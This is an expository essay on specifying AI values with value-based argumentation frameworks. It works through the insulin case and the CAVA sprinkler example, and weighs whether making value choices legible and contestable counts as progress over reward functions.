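# Legibility and contestability as the benefit that remains when values are specified by arguments

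## What is an argument-based value specification, and why is it said only to move the problem?

The value specification problem is how to state what an AI system should pursue so that a system acting on the statement gives people what they want. It is central to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act reliably in line with human values. The problem is hard partly because "human values" is a vague term, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), and a machine needs something precise to act on.

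The usual way to specify an agent's values is with a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does in a given situation. Training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as high as possible. If the agent passes through situations s₁, s₂, … and takes actions a₁, a₂, …, its total is R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …, where R is the reward function. An engineer can write R by hand, for example by giving ten points for delivering a parcel and subtracting one for each minute of delay and a thousand for hitting a pedestrian. A person can read a function like that in full but may still not foresee what an agent will do to maximise it.

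For a task such as holding a helpful conversation, nobody knows how to write R down, so developers have a neural network learn it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. The network, called a reward model, learns to assign numbers that would explain their picks. The standard assumption is that a person picks output x over output y with probability

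exp(βU(x)) / (exp(βU(x)) + exp(βU(y))),

where U is the value of an output to that person and β measures how consistently the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the picks are random, and as β grows they become perfectly reliable. Developers fit U to the recorded comparisons and then train the chatbot to score well on it. The learned reward model does the job of the hand-written function, but it consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can open it and find the line where honesty outranks politeness. So a claim that some other format is easier to read than a reward may be plainly true of learned reward models and much weaker for hand-written ones.

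An argument-based specification is one such format. Designers write down arguments for and against courses of action, record which arguments attack which, label each argument with the value it serves, and rank the values. A fixed rule then determines which arguments are accepted. The method comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI whose work on values grew out of disputes in law and ethics.

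### Arguments, attacks and values

Argument-based value specification builds on a model of argument that Phan Minh Dung proposed in 1995, which ignores what the arguments are about. An argumentation framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is the relation that specifies which of them attacks which. It can be drawn as a directed graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

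An argument should be accepted only if other accepted arguments can answer every attack on it. Bench-Capon restates the definitions behind this idea in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for each of its attackers, some member of S attacks that attacker. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and each member is acceptable with respect to it. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A rule for picking out sets of this kind is called a semantics, and there are several.

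If the graph contains no cycles, it has exactly one preferred extension. You can find it by accepting every argument that has no attacker and rejecting every argument that those attack. Some of the remaining arguments will then have no attackers left, so you accept them too and repeat until every argument has been accepted or rejected.

In Dung's model, an argument that stands defeats every argument it attacks. Bench-Capon thought this wrong for disputes about what to do. Suppose one side wants higher taxes for the sake of equality and the other wants lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. Each side may accept the other's predictions and regard both equality and enterprise as good. They still disagree because they rank the two differently, and pointing out errors of logic will not bring them together. Bench-Capon took from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman the view that an argument's strength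 depends on what its audience cares about.

His value-based argumentation framework (VAF) adds three things to Dung's pair: a set of values, a function val that gives each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values, and it stands for the priorities of one person or group. Write valprefₐ(v, w) for "audience a prefers value v to value w". Then:

> x defeats y for audience a if and only if attacks(x, y) and not valprefₐ(val(y), val(x)).

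An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. It therefore always succeeds when both arguments promote the same value, or when the audience has not ranked their two values. Deleting the attacks that fail leaves what Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, call the defeat graph. That graph is an ordinary Dung framework, so the procedure above applies to it whenever it has no cycles.

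Different audiences can accept different arguments. An argument is objectively acceptable if it stands under every ranking of the values, subjectively acceptable if it stands under at least one, and indefensible if it stands under none. Bench-Capon wanted to identify objectively acceptable arguments because they show where people can agree while still disagreeing about priorities. He treats fact as one more value, which every audience must rank first, so that nobody can escape a true factual objection by caring more about something else.

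### The insulin case

The standard worked example comes from legal philosophy. A diabetic loses her insulin in an accident that is no fault of hers. Before she falls into a coma she runs to the house of another diabetic, finds nobody at home, goes in and uses the owner's insulin. The four arguments below follow the wording in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, an experimental paper that put the case to students:

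- **A (life):** she may take the insulin, because her life depends on it.
- **B (property), attacking A:** she may not, because taking it infringes the owner's property.
- **C (property), attacking B:** she may, if she replaces it after the emergency.
- **D (life), attacking C:** she may, and if she is too poor she need not replace it.

Without values, as in Dung's model, D is accepted because nothing attacks it, and it defeats C. C was B's only attacker, so B is also accepted, and it defeats A. The accepted set is {B, D}. This is strange because someone put D forward on the diabetic's behalf, yet accepting it leads to the rejection of the argument that she may save her own life.

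If life ranks above property, D's attack on C succeeds because D promotes life and C promotes property. C's attack on B also succeeds, since both promote property. B's attack on A fails because B promotes property and A promotes life. Nothing defeats A or D, so both are accepted. D defeats C, the only argument that defeats B, so B is accepted too. The accepted set is {A, B, D}.

When property ranks above life, D's attack on C fails, C's attack on B still succeeds, and B's attack on A now succeeds. Nothing defeats C or D, so both are accepted. C defeats B, A's only attacker, so A is also accepted, giving the set {A, C, D}.

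| Ranking | Attacks that succeed | Accepted set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life above property | D on C, C on B | {A, B, D} |
| Property above life | C on B, B on A | {A, C, D} |
| None | D on C, C on B, B on A | {B, D} |

A and D are accepted under both rankings, so they are objectively acceptable, while B and C are each accepted under only one. On this graph, someone who puts life first and someone who puts property first agree that she may take the insulin, but disagree about whether her permission depends on replacing it.

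The set {A, B, D} contains both the argument that she may take the insulin and the argument that she may not. The definitions allow this because B's attack on A has failed. The audience grants that she infringes someone's property but holds that her life matters more. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) describes the tax dispute in the same way. A person who wants higher taxes can accept that rewarding enterprise is right, but not at the expense of equality. An accepted argument is thus a consideration that still counts, and a machine would need a further rule to choose an act from such considerations.

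### Why specify values with arguments at all?

The case for specifying values by arguments begins with the reasons that preferences leave out. In decision theory, a preference only ranks two options. Suppose a developer has recorded that people prefer the diabetic taking another person's insulin to her dying. The developer cannot tell from this ranking what they would prefer if it were the owner's last dose, because the ranking does not record why they chose as they did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a model without those reasons is unlikely to extend the preferences to new situations in ways that people would endorse.

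Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch the construction in three steps: evaluate, commensurate, decide. A person first judges the options by several separate standards, such as whether someone survives and whether someone loses property. The person then weighs these judgements against each other as far as possible, which yields an ordering that may have gaps, and chooses based on that ordering. A utility function, the numerical summary of someone's preferences, keeps at best the result of the weighing and drops the justification for it. The sketch describes human decisions, and they say in a footnote that they do not mean it as a design for AI systems.

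Their complaint about expected utility theory bears more directly on argument graphs. Under this theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent should pick the action whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. The theory takes the agent's basic preferences as given, so it doesn't help decide how to value animal lives or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. For that, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want theories of normative reasoning, which is reasoning about what one ought to prefer or do. They list Dung's argumentation frameworks among the existing candidates, along with logics of preference and of obligation. They think most of the formal tools exist and still need to be combined with probability theory, decision theory and machine learning. They raise the possibility of using such a framework to check a learned system's output or,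 more ambitiously, of doing most of the reasoning in the formal system and using the learned one to translate inputs and outputs.

This supports argument graphs only up to a point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards in narrow settings where people willingly trade off their values, such as buying groceries. They also object to utility functions for assuming that all values are comparable, and their example is a person who must choose between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure country without political freedom. An audience in the sense of Lisowski and colleagues is a complete strict ranking of the values, which assumes much the same thing. The ranking is also cruder than a reward function in one respect, because it can't express amounts. Once life outranks property, every argument labelled "life" withstands every argument labelled "property", however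 slight the danger to life and however large the loss of property.

### The relocation objection

A VAF records reasons that a reward function leaves out. The relocation objection is that this does not solve the value specification problem, because the calculation only draws out the consequences of choices that someone has already made: which arguments to include, which of them attack which, what value each one promotes, how the values rank, and which semantics to apply. If those choices are right, the verdict will be right, but the hard part is making them, and that happens before the calculation begins. The insulin case shows how much the verdict depends on each choice.

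The first choice is which arguments to include. Without D, the graph is the version that Bench-Capon attributes to the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which A and C stand under either ranking, so the duty to replace the insulin is objectively acceptable. Adding D makes that duty depend on the ranking. Bench-Capon then considers a further argument from life, that taking the insulin endangers the owner, which attacks A. C counters this argument, since an owner who gets her insulin back is in no danger. But C now stands only if property outranks life, so the argument that the diabetic may save her life succeeds only for an audience that ranks life below property.

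A year earlier, Bench-Capon's 2002 paper had reached yet another outcome by representing the same story with six arguments, where the claim that she may do anything to save her own life is indefensible. He concluded that she may take the insulin only if she can replace it before the owner needs it. So Bench-Capon formalised the same story twice and got an argument that stands under every ranking from one graph and an argument that stands under none from the other.

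People can also dispute which arguments attack which. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* notes that Bench-Capon represented the insulin story as a line of four arguments in one paper and as a ring of three in another. It also quotes his treatment of a toy example in which one argument infers that Kerry can fly because she is a bird, and another infers that she cannot because she is a kiwi. Logic alone would suggest that the arguments attack each other, since their conclusions are contradictory. Bench-Capon's policy is to draw the attack in one direction, from the kiwi argument to the bird argument, where that seems clearly to be how the arguments are intended. This is sensible in the toy example, but in a contested moral question people may also disagree about how an argument is intended.

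The value labels may be the riskiest of the choices, though they look the most harmless. When 62 students in the same experimental paper were asked which values the insulin arguments promote, 94% linked B to property alone, as Bench-Capon had. For C, 44% chose life alone, 21% property alone and 27% both. If whoever builds the graph sides with the 44% and labels C "life", an audience that ranks life first still accepts {A, B, D}. For an audience that ranks property first, D now defeats C because the two share a value. B then stands and defeats A, which leaves {B, D}, so this audience no longer accepts that she may take the insulin.

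Ranking life and property is a value judgement, and so, less obviously, is declining to rank them. A cautious designer might leave them unranked on the ground that a machine should not take sides. By the definition of defeat, every attack then succeeds. As the last row of the table shows, A is then not accepted, although it is accepted under either ranking.

The choice of semantics makes no difference to the insulin chain, because the usual rules agree on a graph without cycles. Suppose instead that two diabetics need a single dose, and the arguments for giving it to one and to the other attack each other. Both arguments promote life, so no ranking of values can break the tie. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe how the common rules handle such a dilemma. The cautious grounded semantics accepts neither argument, while the preferred semantics allows either and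 gives no reason to pick one over the other. Bench-Capon regards a cycle within a single value as a sure sign of flawed reasoning, and wants people to resolve such dilemmas before they put them into a VAF. That may be good advice, but it means whoever builds the graph must still resolve the dilemma.

Researchers in the field openly acknowledge this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that identifying the relevant values is generally considered part of formulating the problem. They mention attempts to take the list from psychology, for instance from Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but add that sets of values made up for the problem at hand remain common. Lisowski and colleagues study how a group whose members rank values differently can reach a joint view. They assume that everyone already agrees on the arguments and on the value each one promotes, but call this assumption restrictive because people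 in real disputes often disagree about both.

A more uncomfortable version of the objection is that someone could build the argument graph to produce a verdict they had already chosen. The 2002 paper ends with heuristics for changing a verdict by adding an argument. To make an objectively acceptable argument indefensible, for example, one attacks it with an argument that promotes the same value. Bench-Capon offers the heuristics as a guide to carrying on a dispute after an unwelcome result, which is a legitimate aim, but they would work equally well for fixing the result in advance. The verdict would then look like the output of a neutral calculation, even though it rested on the same judgement an engineer makes when choosing how many points a life is worth.

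The reply is that the choices have only moved, but to a better place. In a graph, a person can find the label on C, work out that the verdict depends on it and object to it, whereas in a learned reward model the corresponding judgement is somewhere among weights that nobody can read. This counts as progress only if someone actually reads the graph, notices the mistake and gets it corrected, which still has to be shown.

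## When would bringing the choices into the open count as progress?

For an audience that puts property first, the diabetic lost her permission to take the insulin just because argument C was labelled "life" instead of "property". If the system's users would have chosen "property", the label "life" is a specification error, meaning a part of a specification that makes the system decide differently from how its authors or users intended.

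Writing the label down helps the diabetic only if several other things happen too, and the reply to the relocation objection amounts to a claim that they do.

| Condition | In the insulin case | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The choices that matter appear in the graph | C carries a written label | Mostly by studying the definitions |
| People can read them | A reader works out that the verdict depends on the label | Experiments with readers |
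| Readers notice errors | Someone sees that "life" is wrong | Experiments with known errors |
| Someone can lodge an objection | The operator has to answer the complaint | Partly by definition, partly from the operator's rules and practice |
| The repair is correct | The new label fixes this verdict and spoils no other | Decide what "correct" means, then measure |
| All this happens more often than with the alternative | The same mistake would have survived longer in a reward function | A side-by-side comparison |

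The first condition is mostly conceptual, because the definition of a VAF fixes which kinds of choice it can represent, and these include value labels. But the system must also use the graph to make its decisions, and whether it does is an empirical question. If a neural network makes the decisions and the graph is only documentation, correcting C's label won't change what the system decides.

The next two conditions are empirical. A graph is legible if the engineers, officials or patients who will actually read it can tell which choices its authors made and what follows from them. This is a harder test than whether a logician can read it.

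A specification is contestable if someone can raise an objection that the system or its operator must assess and, if the objection succeeds, act on. A specification can be legible without being contestable, for example when an operator publishes a graph but discards readers' objections to it.

The formalism can determine which changes would alter a verdict but not which change is right, so repair is partly a conceptual task. Relabelling C, deleting B or reversing the audience's ranking would each get the diabetic her insulin, but only relabelling C corrects the mistake. Deleting B would discard a consideration nobody had disputed, and reversing the ranking would overrule the audience's priorities.

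Moderate failure rates compound across these conditions. If each of the first five held 80% of the time, independently of the others, people would correct only about a third of the errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The sixth condition is met only if that is more than they would have corrected with another format.

### The case for arguing in the open

Perhaps the best argument for openness concerns the reasons nobody thought of. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, start from the frame problem, an old problem in AI about how a machine can tell which facts are relevant to what it is doing. They retell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot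 that deduces the consequences of its actions before it moves, but the bomb goes off while this robot is still proving something about the wagon's wheels.

According to Kuilman and colleagues, designers face the same problem when they specify values. They can't list every relevant reason in advance, the world changes after they finish, and they may have consulted the wrong people. Recommender systems, for example, are designed mostly for adults, but children use them too. A navigation system may work well for years and then send drivers through a wildfire. Kuilman and colleagues therefore want affected people to be able to contest a system at every stage of its life, because a conflict between what the system does and what someone needs is evidence of a missing reason. They insist that this works only if contestation leads to adaptation. A designer has to decide whether the fault lies in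 the context the system takes into account, the goal it pursues or the patterns it picks out, and then fix it.

This argument rests on examples, not an experiment, but it seems right about omissions. It supports contestability much more directly than legibility. A driver heading into a wildfire can complain without having read anything, and the complaint is just as informative if a neural network chose the route. A graph should help with finding the fault afterwards. Kuilman and colleagues say that when a hiring system turns out to be sexist, it is often unclear whether the goal, the data or the learned pattern is to blame. In a graph, people can at least point to the place where an argument ought to be. But Kuilman and colleagues also warn that people often build the context in symbolic systems painstakingly from countless propositions, so replacing it may amount to remaking the tool.

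In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil has a different reason for wanting open argument. He thinks people reason badly alone. He draws on the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who hold that human reasoning evolved to persuade others and to check what they tell us. A lone reasoner therefore collects support for what she already believes. In a group, others look for the counterarguments she neglected, and the outcome improves, provided everybody wants the right answer.

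Modgil applies this to value learning. Inferring human values from behaviour relies on two assumptions: that people's actions reveal their values, and that people know enough to settle moral questions. He doubts both, since people often act badly and are often unsure, especially about new technology. When Britain had to decide what to allow in fertility treatment and embryo research, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to work through the arguments. Modgil would like people and AI systems to deliberate together in a similar way, with the AI contributing information and foresight and the people contributing their values.

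Modgil proposes to run these deliberations as formal dialogues. Each move replies to an earlier one, and a claim is winning if every attack on it is losing. Asking "why?" counts as an attack until the speaker gives a reason. An objection therefore takes effect as soon as someone makes it, which would build the fourth condition in the table into the system. Modgil also wants the ranking of values to be open to argument. In the formalism he describes, an argument for preferring one argument to another attacks the attack between them. For instance, someone could argue that life outranks property here because the owner can easily buy more insulin, which would cancel B's attack on A. Another participant could then dispute that preference. This may move the hard choice up another level, but participants can dispute the stated reason at each level.

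*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) develops the proposal for large language models. In its simplest example, an assistant offers its user a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. She picks Miami, and when the assistant asks why, she cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. A system that stored only her choice might conclude that she likes Florida, but her reason also bears on trips to other places.

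Their second example comes closer to finding an error. A user says abortion should be illegal because all humans have a right to life. The assistant raises the woman's right to choose, the user answers that the right to life takes precedence, and the assistant asks why. Her original claim no longer stands until she answers. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues add that the assistant could ask about the death penalty. If she supports it, she contradicts her own principle, and she may restrict the principle to humans who have not taken a life. This helps a user who would have missed the inconsistency on her own.

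The article calls this inquiry, in contrast to persuasion, where each side tries to win. In an inquiry, participants may attack their own arguments, and the machine is supposed to explore the moral options without steering the user towards one. But the hoped-for formal results assume that participants are honest and make every relevant move the rules allow. The article treats this assumption as reasonable for a joint search for the truth. It is harder to accept when the dialogue is meant to align a system, because the system's honesty is one of the things in question. Both dialogues are invented illustrations, and the article lists what researchers would still have to build, including argument templates made for ethics. An earlier tool for doctors discussing organ transplants showed that general-purpose templates were often too generic to help people write arguments.

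### Is explanation the whole gain?

The case so far depends on somebody reading the arguments. Research on argument-based decision making suggests that, in at least one well-studied setting, deciding by arguments leads to the same decisions as deciding without them, so using arguments would not by itself improve decisions there.

In *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009), Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade distinguish using arguments to select an option from using them to explain or justify an option already chosen. The article offers a general framework for argument-based decisions. It follows their 2006 paper, *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation*, in which they objected that the formulas of decision theory reduce the whole decision to one comparison, so a user can't understand why one option beat another. They therefore rebuilt two such formulas,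 one pessimistic and one optimistic, as procedures that construct arguments for and against each option, weigh them and compare the options.

The pessimistic formula shows what they mean. Give every possible situation s a degree of possibility π(s) between 0 and 1, and every outcome a score u between 0 and 1. The value of an option d is then

min over all s of max(1 − π(s), u(d, s)).

An option is as good as its worst outcome, except that outcomes in nearly impossible situations hardly count. In an invented example, a courier can carry insulin by a valley road or a hill road. Dry weather has possibility 1 and a flood has possibility 0.6. The valley road scores 0.8 when dry and 0.1 in a flood, but the rule raises any flood score below 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to 0.4, so the road's overall score is min(0.8, 0.4) = 0.4. The hill road scores 0.6 when dry and 0.5 in a flood, which gives 0.5, so the courier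 takes the hill road. Someone who sees only the overall scores, 0.5 and 0.4, learns very little. The argument version would explain that a flood is quite possible and would stop a courier in the valley. A local resident could reply that the council has since raised the valley road.

Amgoud and Prade (2004), in *Using Arguments for Making Decisions*, report that when the available knowledge and the goals are each consistent, evaluating decisions by arguments agrees with the standard approach based on possibility theory. The two methods therefore make the same mistakes. The only gain from using arguments in this setting is the explanation, which is worth as much as the corrections and understanding people get from it. That gain is smaller when the alternative is a short explicit formula, since the resident could have objected to the figure of 0.6 or 0.1 if someone had shown it to him.

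Outside this setting, argument-based choice may have further benefits. Amgoud and Prade say that their 2004 method can extend to knowledge or goals that partly contradict each other, whereas most classical approaches assume consistency. That is an advantage for specifying values, because people's goals conflict. But argument-based choice can also do worse than the classical rules. *Extending Argumentation to make good Decisions* shows that Dung's semantics may give counterintuitive results when used for decisions with preferences, because it doesn't properly account for those preferences. The same work shows that argumentation can be treated as a multi-criteria decision problem.

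If the translation works in both directions, an engineer could keep a numerical rule and generate the arguments from it for whoever asks. This would be fine for an explicit rule, but an explanation generated from a learned reward model might not match what the network computes. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explanations added to opaque models "fool's gold". They recommend models that people can interpret directly, so on their view a graph that makes the decision is better than one that only explains it. They admit that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate.

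### Seeing a rule and making sense of it

Critics of transparency attack the middle links of the chain. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), object that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of the transparency ideal, and ask whether opening a black box would be enough even if someone managed it. Applied to argument graphs, the objection is that proponents point to the first condition and assume the rest. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that someone will correct a label because it is in the graph. It doesn't refute the reply when it is stated as a chain, because the chain treats seeing, knowing and governing as separate achievements that each need evidence.

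*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, whose rules people can't understand even when shown them, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people understand without seeing why those should be the rules. If a lender charged more to people who fill in forms in capital letters, a reader would understand the rule but still have no idea whether it was sensible, unfair or a fluke in the data. Selbst and Barocas think that calls for explanation tacitly rely on intuition to judge whether a rule is justified once it is known. Intuition works for obviously good or bad rules but fails on strange ones, and machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have imagined.

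Proponents of argument graphs have a decent answer to this. The capital-letters rule comes from a statistical pattern, whereas an argument normally gets into a hand-built graph because somebody thought it was a reason. Repayment records might also vindicate the capital-letters rule by showing that capital letters do predict default, but it is hard to say what record would vindicate a value judgement that still makes no sense to anyone after careful thought.

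Even when each argument makes sense, the arguments can combine into a verdict that doesn't. Each argument about the insulin is easy to follow, but few people would guess from reading them that the diabetic loses her permission if life and property are left unranked. And if designers let a language model or a data-mining tool write the arguments, those arguments may just restate the strange rules in better prose.

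When intuition isn't enough to evaluate a model, Selbst and Barocas recommend documenting how it was developed, including the options its developers considered but did not choose. An argument graph does a little of this automatically because losing arguments stay in it. A reader can see that the designers considered the owner's property even where the diabetic's life took priority. The designers would need to record separately any arguments they discussed but left out of the graph.

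### Reasons owed even when no error turns up

So far, progress has meant fewer errors, but many people who ask for explanations also want something else. Deeks (2019) discusses American judges who use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge may want to know how the algorithm works because she must give reasons for the sentence, a higher court may reverse her, she cares about due process, and she wants to show that the court acts with integrity. Most of these motives would remain even if the algorithm never made a mistake, and the court would still owe the defendant an explanation for taking away his liberty.

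One can call this a benefit in legitimacy rather than accuracy. Kuilman and colleagues allow for it when they note that people can see contestability as procedural justice, which gives those affected a voice. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, links explanation to the needs of someone who must know how a decision was made to challenge or appeal it. On such views, if a system refuses a patient a drug, she has a claim to the reasons, even if she finds no fault in them and still doesn't get the drug.

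The two benefits depend on different parts of the chain. A few engineers could secure accuracy by reading and correcting the graph in private, even if the patient never heard of it. For legitimacy, the patient or her representative must be able to read the reasons, those reasons must be the ones that actually decided her case, and someone must answer her objection. Legitimacy does not require a higher detection rate, which is the share of specification errors that reviewers find.

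So the argument for legitimacy holds even if readers are poor at spotting errors. But it should not replace the argument for accuracy. A system that mistakenly refuses more patients and gives each of them excellent reasons may be less acceptable than a cruder one that gets more cases right. Selbst and Barocas likewise include dignity and autonomy among the reasons to want explanations, but conclude that those values do not fully address the concerns about automated decisions.

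### Counting the errors that remain

The benefit in accuracy is easier to discuss with a formula. Let n be the number of errors in a specification before review, d the detection rate, and r the share of detected errors that end in a correct repair. Reviewers find nd errors and get ndr of them properly fixed, so

errors left = n(1 − dr).

The first three conditions in the table determine d, and the next two determine r. The last condition requires calculating the results for each format and comparing them.

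In an invented example, an argument graph starts with 12 errors, reviewers find 45% of them, and 80% of the repairs are correct. That leaves 12 × (1 − 0.45 × 0.8) ≈ 7.7 errors. A reward function for the same task starts with 5 errors, reviewers find 25%, and half the repairs are correct, which leaves 5 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 4.4. Reviewers find a larger share of the graph's errors and repair them correctly more often, but the graph still ends up with more errors. To match the reward function, the graph's reviewers would have to find about 79% of its errors, or, at the original rates, the graph would have to start with no more than six.

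A graph could plausibly start with more errors, since whoever writes it has to settle more things. With four arguments there are 12 ordered pairs, each of which may or may not be an attack, along with four value labels and a ranking. With 20 arguments there are 380 pairs. The hand-written reward for delivering parcels had three numbers. But most of the 380 pairs are obviously not attacks, and a short reward function can go badly wrong by leaving something out, such as any penalty for hitting a cyclist. A fair count has to include omissions and should weight errors by harm. A learned reward model has no separate parts to count, so one would have to count wrongly decided cases instead.

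Whether this counts as progress also depends on what it is compared with. AI developers now often state values in plain language, in constitutions and model specifications that anyone can read. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises this approach for relying on a language model to interpret text that lacks the structure to support reliable reasoning about values. It calls for structured models of value in which people can debate and refine the reasons, but describes such models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Because plain text is already readable, the case for using a graph instead has to rest on readers being able to work out what follows from the words.

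The formula makes one optimistic assumption about review, that a failed repair leaves the old error in place and does no further damage. If each failed repair also introduces one new error, the number left becomes n(1 − dr + d(1 − r)). The invented graph then ends with about 8.8 errors instead of 7.7, and the reward function still has the 5 it started with. When only half the repairs succeed, finding more errors no longer reduces the total.

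## Which choices does an argument graph show, and which does it leave hidden?

Reviewers can correct only the choices they can find. In a system built around an argument graph, some of the designer's choices appear in the graph. The designer may have written others in a settings file or a line of code, where a determined reader could look them up. The rest are hidden, because nobody wrote them down or because they exist only as learned numbers.

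A system's rules can be readable without stating its values. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, which covers 57 articles, Morgan and Wyner distinguish systems that represent values explicitly from systems whose designers only arrange for the behaviour to fit them. One system of the second kind allocates school places. It is meant to improve educational equality, but its rules mention only things like whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability. Someone could read every rule and still have to guess at the value behind them. The labels in a VAF remove the need to guess, provided they are right.

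### Two mistakes with the same victim

In the insulin case, A (life) is the argument that the diabetic may take the insulin. B (property) attacks A, C (property) attacks B, and D (life) attacks C. For an audience that ranks property above life, the correct accepted set is {A, C, D}.

Suppose whoever built the graph labelled D "property" instead of "life", an easy mistake since D is about whether she must replace what she took. C and D now promote the same value, so D defeats C. With C defeated, nothing defeats B, and B defeats A because this audience puts property first. The accepted set becomes {B, D}, and she may no longer take the insulin. The error is three attacks away from A, so a reader who checks only A's label, B's label and the attack between them will find nothing wrong.

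If the label is restored but C's attack on B is left out, D's attack on C fails, as it should, so C and D both stand. But C no longer defends A. B has no attackers left, and it defeats A.

| Graph | Property above life | Life above property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | {A, C, D} | {A, B, D} |
| D labelled "property" | {B, D} | {A, B, D} |
| C's attack on B left out | {B, C, D} | {A, B, D} |

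Neither mistake changes the answer for an audience that puts life first. A designer who puts life first and tests the graph only with her own ranking could therefore get the right answer every time and still release a graph with either mistake in it.

The wrong label is on the page, so a reader who checks all four labels will at least look at it. The missing attack is an omission, and nothing on the page is false. Ten of the twelve ordered pairs of arguments in the faulty graph have no arrow, and to find the mistake a reader has to check whether each of them should have one.

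Missing attacks are still the milder kind of omission, because the number of pairs of arguments is finite and a program could list them all. Some missing attacks can also be detected from the graph's structure. If C attacks nothing, neither C nor D can affect A, so it is odd that they are in the graph. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) requires every argument in a decision graph to have a path to at least one of the options under consideration. A program that checked for this, with A as the option, would flag the faulty insulin graph.

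An argument that nobody thought of leaves no such trace. Removing D leaves Coleman's version of the case, which is well formed but contains nothing to indicate that the diabetic's poverty might matter.

### What stands in for a value

Values such as "life" and "property" are abstract, so a machine needs measurable proxies for them. In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues make choosing these proxies part of the specification. They connect each value to features, which are observable aspects of the situation. Their example is a garden sprinkler with two values, functioning (keeping the garden watered) and conservation (not wasting water). The proxy for functioning is whether the garden is wet, and the proxy for conservation is whether the sprinkler uses any water. The designer then adds preferences, which the paper calls perspectives. A watered garden is preferred for functioning, using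 no water is preferred for conservation, and the system as a whole puts functioning first.

An argument in CAVA consists of an option, a feature, and the chain of values leading from that feature to a root value at the top of the hierarchy. The attacks between arguments follow from the perspectives and are not drawn by hand. In the sprinkler example, two options and two features give four arguments. By default, the argument for turning the sprinkler on to water the garden attacks both arguments for leaving it off, and neither attacks it back. It is the only acceptable argument, so the sprinkler runs.

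The designer can also define contexts, which change the model when some condition holds. The rain context records that the garden gets watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and it removes the priority of functioning over conservation. Leaving the sprinkler off now satisfies both values, so it stays off.

This answers one part of the relocation objection, because people can't dispute the direction of an arrow if it is determined by a rule. The designer instead exercises judgement in setting the perspectives and expected outcomes, which are harder to see. McKinlay and colleagues' diagram of the value hierarchy leaves out the perspectives.

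| Choice | In the sprinkler example | Where a reader finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values and their proxies | Functioning: watered or not. Conservation: water used or not | In the graph |
| Preferences and priorities | Functioning comes first | Elsewhere, in the formal model |
| Expected outcomes | Turning it on waters the garden | Elsewhere, in the formal model |
| Contexts | The changes made when the weather is "rain" | Elsewhere, in the list of contexts |
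| How to measure a feature or condition | What counts as "rain" or "watered" | Hidden, unless someone documents it |
| Values and features left out | Perhaps a neighbour's path that gets wet | Hidden |

Suppose the weather service reports "rain" during a drizzle that barely dampens the soil. The rain context switches on, the model treats the garden as watered, and the sprinkler stays off while the plants dry out. The graph has the same arguments, attacks and verdict as it would after a soaking rain. A reader can see that wetness stands in for functioning and that rain is supposed to provide it, and she could object to either. But she can't see what the weather service counts as rain, and unless she thinks to ask, the first sign of the bad proxy will be dry plants.

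Proxies can also be too coarse. This garden is either watered or not watered, so no state represents a waterlogged garden. A gardener might notice this from the list of states, but she would again have to spot an omission.

CAVA makes forgotten preferences especially hard to spot, because a missing perspective counts as having no preference. A designer who forgot to put functioning first would write the same model as one who deliberately preferred neither value. In either case, under McKinlay and colleagues' definitions, an argument for watering and an argument for saving water would both be acceptable on a dry day, with neither option favored. Leaving two values unranked removes the attack between them in CAVA but makes every attack between them succeed in a VAF, so someone who learned to read one kind of graph could easily misjudge the same gap in the other.

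The printed sprinkler model contains what looks like a slip. One of its four outcome entries should record that the garden stays dry if the sprinkler is off, but it instead gives "not watered" as the amount of water used when the sprinkler is on. The later passage about rain has the correct entry, so the example still works. Still, the slip reached the published paper even though a model with four entries is about as legible as a specification gets. The entry also breaks two of CAVA's rules, because "not watered" isn't a possible state of water use and an option can't put one feature into two states. Software could check both rules automatically, and McKinlay and colleagues list an implementation as future work.

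### Where reasons turn into numbers

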